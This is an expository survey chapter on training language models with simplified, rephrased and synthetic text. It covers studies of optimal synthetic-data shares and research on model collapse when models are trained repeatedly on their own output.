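Most of the student models in the last section learned one task, such as translating or solving math problems. Pretraining has to teach a model vocabulary, grammar and facts at the same time, so plainer training text could do more harm there. A fair test compares models trained on two versions of the same text. Comparing models trained on Wikipedia with models trained on children's books wouldn't isolate the effect of plainer text, because the two also cover different subjects.

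### Web pages in plainer words

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web text with shorter sentences, more common words and simpler structures. The model worked on one paragraph at a time, because it tended to summarize longer documents instead of simplifying them. When a rewritten paragraph was much longer or shorter than the original, the researchers dropped it from both the original and simplified text.

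Simplification cut the number of distinct words by 47%, from 5.23 million to 2.76 million, and lowered the unigram entropy from 10.58 to 9.87 bits. The simplified version was also 8% shorter, but by Heaps' law that would remove only about 5% of the distinct words. Many of the lost words were probably names, numbers and misspellings. The rewriting made the text both simpler and less varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

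The content stayed only roughly the same. In one example, the writer is sitting in an office, feeling bad about not having objected to a man's comments. The simplified version leaves out the office and turns the man into "someone".

Velasco and Roque trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on each version. They tested the models on seven language tasks after fine-tuning, and ran other tests without fine-tuning. This table averages the scores over the six sizes.

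| Test | Original text | Simplified text | Sizes at which simplified text did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks after fine-tuning | 69.0 | 69.2 | 3 of 6 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 70.7 | 70.8 | 3 of 6 |
| Grammar (BLiMP supplement) | 60.4 | 62.0 | 6 of 6 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 54.4 | 53.9 | 1 of 6 |
| Following people and things through a text | 24.5 | 20.7 | 2 of 6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 38.7 | 35.9 | 1 of 6 |
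| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 58.4 | 58.9 | 4 of 6 |

After fine-tuning, models pretrained on the original text and models pretrained on the simplified text scored almost the same, about 6 to 9 points above models with no pretraining. Without fine-tuning, the models trained on the original text did better on knowledge and on keeping track of things through a text, where the models trained on simplified text barely beat chance (20%). The models trained on simplified text did better on grammar, but only on the supplement.

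Most of these gaps are small, and the researchers pretrained each model only once. The supplement result is more convincing than its size suggests because it held at every model size. The models trained on simplified text also received about 15% fewer tokens, which may explain part of their deficit in knowledge.

Velasco and Roque found that as models shrank from 500 million parameters, perplexity rose faster on the original text than on the simplified text, most sharply for the smallest model. Part of the difference arises because the same increase in bits per token adds more perplexity points when the starting perplexity is higher. If a smaller model needs half a bit more per token, its perplexity rises by 41%, which is 4 points from a starting value of 10 but 8 points from 20. The result also doesn't show that small models learn more from simple text. After fine-tuning, the smallest model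 scored 67.1 with simplified text and 67.4 with the original, so it didn't show the advantage that weak students gained from simpler translations.

A better-known experiment, *TinyStories* (2023), also simplified the subject matter. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 write short stories using only words that three- and four-year-olds know. According to Velasco and Roque, small models trained on these stories could write coherent, fluent text. A model evidently doesn't need to be large or trained on web-scale text to write fluently within a child's vocabulary, but it can learn only a little about the world from such stories.

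### Simplifying text before translating it

Many languages have too little text to pretrain a good model. One remedy is to machine-translate English text into those languages. Simpler English should be easier to translate, so simplifying the text first might reduce errors but also make it less varied.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested this trade-off for Indonesian and Tamil. They collected about 4 billion tokens of English from the web, books, academic papers and Wikipedia, simplified it with the same Llama model, and machine-translated both versions. Simplification cut the number of distinct English words from 12.70 million to 9.56 million and the entropy from 10.77 to 10.34 bits. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on each translation, and others on native Indonesian and Tamil text.

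At every size and in both languages, models trained on translations of simplified English were worse at predicting native text than models trained on translations of the unsimplified English. A shortage of training text can't explain this in Tamil, where the simplified version came to 5.2 billion tokens after translation, more than the unsimplified version's 4.8 billion. Velasco and Roque think the cause is probably that simplification reduced the variety of words and sentence structures.

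Two other causes are possible. First, the simplifying model sometimes changed the content. For example, in a fragment about a computer that ran at 33 MHz, it added that Intel had made the machine. Second, native text isn't written in a simplified style, so a model trained on short, plain sentences may give it a lower probability even if it has learned just as much.

Other tests fit the second explanation better. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to recognize sentiment or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, neither version was consistently ahead, and most gaps were within 1 or 2 points. On a test of grammar, the unsimplified version was ahead in four of six comparisons and tied in the other two. (In Indonesian, though, all the models trained only on translations scored around 50%, which is chance.)

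Velasco and Roque then continued training the models on native text, using 1 billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil. On the grammar test, models that started with simplified text were now ahead in three comparisons and behind in three. All the models, including those that started with simplified text, predicted native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, they also did better than models trained on twice as much native text.

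Translated text was therefore useful for initial training even when the translation was poor. The system that translated into Tamil scored only 4.6 BLEU, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian, though BLEU tends to be low for languages that build long words from many parts. Unlike a back-translation system, these models also learned to write the flawed text, but later training on native text evidently corrected much of what they had learned.

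Indonesian models first trained on translations were worse at detecting toxic language than those trained only on native text, even after extra native training. When fine-tuned for this task, they scored between 47.6 and 49.6, while the native-only models scored between 52.6 and 54.7. Velasco and Roque attribute this to cultural nuance, and translated English web pages probably contain few of the insults that Indonesians use.

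### Rephrasing web text on a large scale

In both studies, researchers told a model to simplify text, and the largest model they trained had 774 million parameters. Developers who rephrase web pages for pretraining usually want clearer, better-organized text instead, and they train much larger models on it.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a fairly small model to rewrite existing web pages in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, and then training a new model on both the rewritten and the original pages. According to *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DatologyAI, this made pretraining more than three times as fast.

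In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare kinds of synthetic text. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to turn web pages into encyclopedia-style articles or lists of questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters on topics taken from the pages. They measured how well the trained models predicted English text from sources such as books, patents and Wikipedia.

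With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. A model trained on one third textbook chapters overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds textbook chapters did not.

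The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so it was easy to improve. One page advertising a Porsche intercooler repeated its title three times among menu labels. The rephrased version had orderly paragraphs, but it also added a claim that the part was "an ideal choice" for Porsche owners. Discarding such pages with a good filter might have produced some of the same gain.

*BeyondWeb* compares several synthetic datasets, each making up 40% of a mixture with ordinary web text. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

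| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With questions and answers, as in *Rephrasing the Web* | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia (new textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With rephrased text from Nemotron-CC | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model needed only 23.2 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture to match the results of training on 180 billion tokens of web text. But DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the rephrasing method, because BeyondWeb started from selected, high-quality pages, while the question-and-answer set started from ordinary ones.

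A smaller experiment in the same paper makes a fairer comparison. It used 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and trained each model for 20 billion tokens. A model trained on the text twice scored 45.5, while one trained on it once, along with a rephrased version of the same pages, scored 49.2.

Niklaus and colleagues also found that adding rewritten text worked better than training on carefully filtered text alone. A model trained on their high-quality web pages scored 11.82 on a set of 12 benchmarks. When the researchers replaced half of those pages with tutorials that a model had written from high-quality pages, the score rose to 14.30. When the tutorials were made from low-quality pages instead, the score was 12.99, still higher than with high-quality pages alone.

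### How much of the text should be synthetic

The experiments disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Two 2026 papers looked at how that share changes with scale. *Continually self-improving AI* reports results for models with 3 and 6 billion parameters. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained models with up to 22 billion parameters for *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*.

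| Study | Trained models (parameters) | What the researchers measured | Best share of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | Prediction of general English text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Twelve benchmarks | 60% to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | Text prediction and question answering | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | Text prediction and question answering | About 25% |
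| Roberts and colleagues | Up to 22 billion | Prediction of general web text | Under 10%, rising to 32% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tests. Rephrased text often consists of questions with answers, or math problems with solutions, which helps most on tests in the same form. Roberts and colleagues found this within a single study, where their estimate of the best share of rephrased text levels off at 32% for predicting general web text and 77% for question answering, and reaches 100% for math and code.

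They also counted the cost of producing the synthetic text, which the other scaling studies they discuss ignored. Their formula for the loss is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the share of rephrased text, and T the amount of natural text available. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and it depends on the mixture. F is a penalty for repeating natural text. The total number of computing operations is about

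C = 6ND + 4MRD

where M is the number of parameters in the model that does the rephrasing. Training costs 6N operations per token, and rephrasing costs 4M, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version.

The rephrasing model had 1.7 billion parameters, so generating a token with it takes about 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on that token, but only 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. This is one reason the best share of rephrased text rises with the compute budget. A developer who can download the rephrased text for free should use more of it than the formula recommends, especially for a small model.

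Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the best mixture for a run 33 times as large. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rephrased text. As predicted, the model trained on 32% rephrased text had the lowest loss. It needed 0.983 bits per byte to encode general web text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on natural text.

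The improvement varied widely across the 16 sources in the test. About a third of the total came from programming code, where the natural training text was weak and the rephrasing model had learned from large code collections. Tweets and forum posts also became easier to predict, even though the rephrased text consisted of tutorials, tables, FAQs and math problems. On Wikipedia the gain was only about 1%, and on two collections of ordinary web pages the model trained without rephrased text was very slightly better.

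Researchers also disagree about whether the benefit shrinks as models grow. Kang and colleagues extrapolated from models with up to 3 billion parameters and found synthetic text less helpful for larger ones, at least with a fixed 50 billion tokens of training. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that projected no benefit from paraphrases beyond 7 billion parameters, but their own 22-billion-parameter run is evidence against that projection.

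### Training on rephrased text alone

Niklaus and colleagues tried four formats with and without original web text. For comparison, the best natural corpus they tested scored 13.77.

| Format | Rephrased text alone | Half rephrased, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text helped every format, mostly by improving scores on everyday language and common sense. The math problem format alone still beat the best natural corpus, so a model can learn a lot from rephrased text without seeing the originals. The mixtures kept some of the weakness in common sense. The table format scored far above the natural corpus in reading comprehension but below it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (7.66 against 9.25).

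For a narrow purpose, rephrased text alone can be the better choice. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, replacing all the natural text with rephrased text lowered the loss on math answers from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte, and on code from 1.04 to 0.53. However, the natural text was educational web pages, which contain little code, so a developer with a good code collection would gain less.

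### Why plainer documents can still help

A rephrased document may have a smaller vocabulary than its source, but a mixture also contains originals. Suppose a corpus is half original web text from the first experiment in this section and half the simplified version. It still has all 5.23 million distinct words of the original, and its entropy is at least the average of the two halves' entropies, about 10.2 bits. The typical document is simpler, but a model can still learn from the rare words, which make up a smaller share of the text.

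Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the rephrased text replaces. If a developer has plenty of good natural text, each rephrased page replaces a new page that the model could have been trained on. If natural text is scarce, the rephrased page replaces a repeat of one already used in training, and an exact repeat adds no variety.

Roberts and colleagues tested the second situation. They limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters for up to the equivalent of 24 passes over it. With natural text alone, predictions got worse after three passes. At every model size, replacing some of the repeated text with rephrased text gave a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rephrased text they tried rose from 13% when training lasted the equivalent of three passes to 71% when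 it lasted 24.

The rephrasing model in this experiment was the same size as the model it helped to train, and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens. The researchers taught it to rephrase using only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. Little of the gain can therefore have come from the stronger model's knowledge, so rephrasing must have made the existing text more useful. For question answering, though, natural text alone was still best up to six passes over the data.

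Larger or more capable rephrasing models do not necessarily produce better training text. In *BeyondWeb*, models trained on text rephrased by models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, so most of the improvement came between 1 and 3 billion. Of four families of rephrasing models, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text. Kang and colleagues likewise found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from an 8-billion one, and sometimes worse.

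Part of the benefit comes from fitting the same information into fewer tokens. *BeyondWeb* reports that adding plain summaries of web pages raised the average score from 45.5 to 46.7, nearly as much as adding Cosmopedia's new textbooks (47.1). In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens, while their encyclopedia-style rephrasings averaged 708. A model with a fixed training budget can cover more subjects in the shorter form, but it misses whatever the rephrasing left out.

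Format also matters. *BeyondWeb* estimates that less than 4% of web text is conversational, but people mostly use language models by asking them questions. To test how much of the gain this mismatch explains, DatologyAI raised the share of natural conversational text to 50%. Accuracy rose only from 43.2 to 44.1. However, rephrased text may fit particular benchmarks more closely than natural conversations do, and Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking such a fit for better data in general.

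In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, and its word frequencies were further from those of the test texts. Mixtures containing it still led to better predictions.

Variety among the rephrased documents seems to matter. *BeyondWeb* finds that the gains from a single style of synthetic text level off during long training runs, while those from many styles keep growing. Niklaus and colleagues compared two rephrasing models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, each with 1.7 billion parameters. In a sample of 1,000 math problems, all of Qwen's outputs had both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But in a larger sample, 76% of Qwen's outputs began with "Problem:". Across the four formats, training on SmolLM2's text gave an average score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for Qwen's.

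Niklaus and colleagues call this sameness "template collapse" and blame it for Qwen's lower score. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting, so it may have been better at it. Across a wider set of outputs, more rigid formatting correlated only weakly with worse results (−0.29).

### Missing insults and rare grammar

Two narrower experiments looked at what happens when synthetic text lacks particular words or sentence patterns, and when it supplies them.

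Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, fine-tuned a model to rewrite toxic sentences politely, which requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They had language models add insults to human-written neutral sentences, so the fine-tuned model's input was synthetic, as in back-translation.

Models trained on human-written toxic sentences scored highest, at 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, fluency and preserved meaning. Models trained on synthetic versions of the same neutral sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained 293 to 367. Qwen3-32B used its most common swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data.

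Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the narrow range of insults caused the lower scores, but their counts only partly support this. The detoxifier trained on the synthetic set with the fewest different insults left 37 kinds of insult in its output, almost as few as the one trained on human data (34). A detoxifier trained on a set with 342 different insults left 45. Accuracy also mattered. When the models added insults to negative film reviews instead, scores fell to between 0.322 and 0.362, even though two of these sets had more than 370 different insults. The scores fell mainly because the trained systems no longer preserved the meaning.

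Synthetic text can also add what natural text lacks. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) started with a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million tokens of web text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. This model did worse than chance on nine of BLiMP's 67 sentence patterns. One pattern concerns "only" and "ever". For example, "Only the boy who knew Ann ever sang" is grammatical, but "The boy who only knew Ann ever sang" is not.

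For each pattern, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with synthetic documents and trained a new model. The documents covered many genres and contained about 3,000 sentences with the pattern. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4% on the "only" pattern and from 37.2% to 78.9% on a pattern with reflexive pronouns. Llama 3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, reached 49.6% on the reflexive pattern. About 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3% on that pattern.

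Accuracy improved on eight of the nine patterns, although it stayed below 50% on two of those eight. Synthetic documents without the target patterns lowered accuracy on six of the nine, so the gains came from the examples of the patterns. The documents used the same sentence templates as the test, so the improvement is partly due to teaching to the test. Overall grammar scores generally stayed the same or rose slightly.

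The effect was also erratic. On the "only" pattern, a dose of 0.01% gave 41.9% accuracy, while 0.1% gave 31.0%. The model was tiny by current standards, so the same doses might not work in a large one. Still, deliberately chosen synthetic sentences can make training text more varied where natural text has few examples.

### What developers disclose

Several leading developers acknowledge using synthetic text in pretraining, but few give details. Niklaus and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but gives no amounts. DatologyAI, which produced the paper, has a commercial interest in showing that the practice is widespread.

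Microsoft's Phi models relied on new textbook-style material, the kind of text that did worst in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Kang and colleagues report that Phi-4's developers argue such text improves reasoning when the training budget is large, but acknowledge that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge and a greater tendency to make things up. Meta described using synthetic reasoning examples for Llama 4 in a separate stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

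Open projects disclose much more. Niklaus and colleagues released all 486 billion tokens of their rephrased corpus, FinePhrase, along with the prompts, and reported that generating it took about 14,700 hours on H100 graphics processors. The developers of the Trinity models published the number of synthetic tokens they generated and the total number of tokens used in training. Outsiders lack such figures for the leading commercial models, so they can't tell whether those models' shares of synthetic text are close to the ones that worked best in these experiments.

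## Training models repeatedly on model output

The rephrasing experiments stopped after researchers trained one model on text that another had written. If the new model writes the training text for a third, and the third for a fourth, each may lose something the previous one still had. Researchers call this decline model collapse, although their definitions differ. A generation is one round of training a model and having it write the next training set.

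### How small losses compound

Suppose a word makes up a share p of human text, and a program draws n words at random. Each draw misses the word with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A word with a frequency of one in a million has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a million draws. A model that copies the word frequencies in its training text will never use a word that is missing from that text, and neither will any later model trained on its output. A word that appears in the first round can still be lost in the next.

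This table shows the chance that a word has disappeared after repeated rounds of a million draws.

| Share of the original text | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

On average, each word's share stays the same, because the surviving words become more common. A one-in-a-million word that survives ten rounds becomes about six times as common. Real language models lose words less easily than this, since they give some probability to words they haven't seen in the latest training text.

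The second result concerns spread. Draw n numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from that one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

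The first term on the right averages σ² and the second averages σ²/n. The expected variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n) after one generation and σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t generations. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. A quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends up at 75% of its starting value, although the two changes average zero. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while the variance of a few chains grows enough to keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model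 Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical chain is the better guide, because developers train one series of models and can't average over many.

This kind of random loss is slow when the samples are large. With a million numbers per generation, the variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. But rare words start disappearing in the first generation.

Decoding can reduce variety faster. In the earlier example, people use three translations 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If each model learns its training text exactly but generates text at a temperature of 0.7, the output after k generations is the same as sampling from the original distribution at a temperature of 0.7ᵏ. The most common translation rises to 69% after one generation, 79% after two and 98% after five. A larger sample wouldn't prevent this, because decoding favors the most common translation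 in every generation.

### Fine-tuning on the previous model's text

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language model experiments on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens in the training articles, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 with beam search. They trained the next generation of the model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original.

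Training on synthetic text alone made perplexity on real articles 20 to 28 points worse. In a second version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original text in every generation and trained for ten passes instead of five, and performance got only slightly worse.

Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The models were losing the unusual parts of human text and introducing new errors. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. A strong penalty on repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

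Beam search probably made the decline worse, since it selects high-probability wording in every generation. The experiment can't show how fast the same models would have degraded with unrestricted sampling.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety more directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M for six generations on each of three tasks, starting each generation from a new copy of the original model. The first generation trained on human text, and each later generation trained on the output of the one before it. In the table, the wording score is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct, in samples of fixed length. The other two scores are the average distance between parse trees and the average distance between sentence embeddings. Higher scores mean more variety on all three measures.

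| Task and measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries, syntax | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries, meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts, wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Scientific abstracts, syntax | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Scientific abstracts, meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories, wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
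| Stories, syntax | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories, meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Variety of wording fell in every task, while variety of meaning hardly changed. However, Guo and colleagues note that the sentences within a text became less coherent. Real abstracts in their field often end with a link to code or data, and the later models added one such link after another, which caused some of the decline.

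Repeated training did not cause all of the gap, because the first generation, trained only on human text, accounts for 83% of the lost variety in wording for stories. Decoding is a likely reason, since the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling. They conclude that variety declined fastest in stories, the most creative task. That is true of syntax, but on this measure of wording, stories declined least after the first generation. The comparison between tasks is also weak because their sampling settings differed.

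For stories, discarding the 20% of synthetic texts that a classifier rated least linguistically acceptable made the decline much steeper, probably because such filters favor ordinary sentences. Adding human stories that no earlier model had seen, which made up about a fifth of the training examples, slowed the decline only slightly.

Human text seems to have helped more in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, though they added less of it than Guo and colleagues did. But Shumailov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human writing, while Guo and colleagues measured how varied the models' own writing was. A small share of human text may help a model keep predicting human writing well without keeping its own writing varied.

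### Eleven generations of self-training

Overall scores can hide changes in opposite directions. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 features of English in text from five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters (GPT-2, three sizes of Pythia, and OPT-1.3B). In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them for one pass, with no human text added. Liu compared the output of generations 0 to 10.

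Liu gave each feature a "structural depth", the smallest number of nested grammatical relations it needs. The table shows how often per token GPT-2 used each feature in generation 10 compared with generation 0.

| Depth | Change in each feature | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connectives such as "however" +126%, hedges such as "perhaps" +44%, em dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
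| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, conjunctions at the start of a sentence +19%, coordination −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% | −10% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2%, relative clauses −28%, irregular past tense −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% | −47% |
| 3 | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Meanwhile, common measures of complexity and variety rose. Average parse-tree depth went from 3.8 to 5.6, average word length from 4.9 to 6.2 characters, and the type-token ratio in stretches of 100 words from 0.89 to 0.98. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, which means the text became much more predictable to the model. Judged only by tree depth and type-token ratio, the text would seem to have become richer.

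Liu attributes the pattern to depth, the number of correct choices a model has to make in a row to write a structure such as a passive or a subjunctive. If each choice succeeds with probability p, a structure of depth d appears with probability of roughly pᵈ. The first model therefore underuses deep structures, the next model is trained on fewer examples of them, and the shortage grows. The usual explanation is instead that rare features disappear first because samples miss them. Across the five models together, depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the rate of loss, compared with 0.225 for frequency.

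### Whether depth predicts what disappears

For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.373, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). When Liu repeated the GPT-2 experiment with three random seeds for six generations, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.18.

Liu replies that 17 features are too few to detect a moderate effect in one model. The other four models had correlations of 0.50 to 0.71. Each was significant on its own, but only two remained significant after correcting for testing five models. Counting the same features five times would overstate the evidence, so Liu also averaged each feature across the models, which gave a correlation of 0.66 (p = 0.004).

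But results from the other models support a weaker claim than those from GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, depth-2 features became 25% more common on average. In Pythia-1.4B, passives fell by 50%, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%. In all the models, shallow features gained more, or lost less, than deep ones. Questions nearly disappeared only in GPT-2, and the prompts probably contributed to this, since all 32 were openings of declarative sentences. Liu treats the losses of question and exclamation marks as upper limits.

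The depth labels are also debatable. An exclamation mark has depth 0 and a question mark depth 2, because a question usually changes the word order. Em dashes have depth 0 and parentheses depth 2, though writers often use them for the same purpose. Regular past-tense verbs such as "walked" have depth 1 and irregular ones such as "went" have depth 2. Liu gives irregular verbs the higher label because they appeared more often in embedded clauses, but that describes where they occur rather than their grammar.

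These choices affect the result. Ranking GPT-2's features by their total change gives a correlation of 0.38 with depth. Giving question marks and parentheses depth 0, like the exclamation mark and em dash, lowers the correlation to 0.05. Liu chose the labels before measuring any changes, and found that moving irregular verbs to depth 1 left the pooled result significant. Leaving out question and exclamation marks raised the pooled correlation to 0.57. These checks make it less likely that one feature produced the result, but they don't test other reasonable ways of labeling the punctuation.

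Another problem is that the sampling settings included a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a token less probable once it has appeared in the text. This directly raises the type-token ratio. A ratio of 0.98 means 98 different words in every hundred, which is hardly possible in ordinary English because words like "the" and "of" recur so often. The penalty also applies to periods, which could make sentences longer and their syntax trees deeper, and to forms of "be", which could make passives rarer. Each new model learned from penalized text and generated its own under the same penalty. The penalty can't explain every change, though, since em dashes became more common despite it.

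Longer sentences would also explain the deeper trees better than Liu's explanation. Liu attributes them to chains of coordinated phrases rather than nested clauses, but coordination became less common and subordinate clauses per sentence rose by 33%.

To address doubts about sampling, Liu ran five generations with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. Depth-2 features fell by 26.5%, and features at depths 0 and 1 fell by about 11%. So the greater loss of deep features doesn't depend on the original sampling settings, but the rise in surface features does.

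Liu also trained GPT-2 on new human web text in every generation instead of its own output. The features hardly changed, and the correlation with depth was 0.04. This is good evidence that self-training caused the changes in GPT-2, regardless of why some features were affected more than others.

### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing human text

In the main experiments so far, each generation's synthetic text replaced the earlier text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding the new text to all the earlier text.

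Researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models. Each model then generated a dataset as large as the original to train the next one. When each new dataset replaced the previous data, later models became steadily worse at predicting stories like the originals. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was writing invented words such as "possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier data instead, the prediction error stayed the same or fell.

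Accumulating data also made the training sets larger. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers let the replacement datasets grow at the same rate. Models trained on those datasets still got worse, but more slowly.

A simple mathematical case shows why. Suppose the first model fits a straight line to T human data points that contain random noise. It then produces T new points from its line, with the same amount of fresh noise. Under replacement, the second model fits only these points, so it keeps the first line's error and adds one of its own. Later errors add up in the same way. If E is the first model's expected squared error, then after n generations

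error with replacement = E × n

When data accumulate, the points from generation i make up only 1/i of the total at the time they are added. Their noise therefore moves the line by 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error:

error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ E × π²/6

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. If the data are entirely synthetic but grow in size, the terms are roughly 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum keeps growing slowly.

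| Generation | Replacement | Growing replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but it can still be up to 64% higher than that of the model trained on the original data alone. If every added batch had been human data, the error would have fallen to roughly 1/n of its starting value. The synthetic points here contain no new information about the true line, unlike synthetic text that has passed a useful check or comes from a more capable model.

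The bound also covers only average error, not variety. A rare word in the original text stays in an accumulating dataset, but it can become much rarer. If no later model uses it, then once the dataset holds ten equal batches, the word's share is a tenth of what it was. Similarly, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate, the generated faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

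*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation avoids collapse only if the data and model satisfy certain mathematical conditions.

### Scaling when rare text is missing

A model's error normally falls predictably as its training data grows, partly because more data includes more of the rare cases. More synthetic data may not include more of them. If a model has stopped using a rare construction, a new model won't learn it from another billion words of the old model's output.

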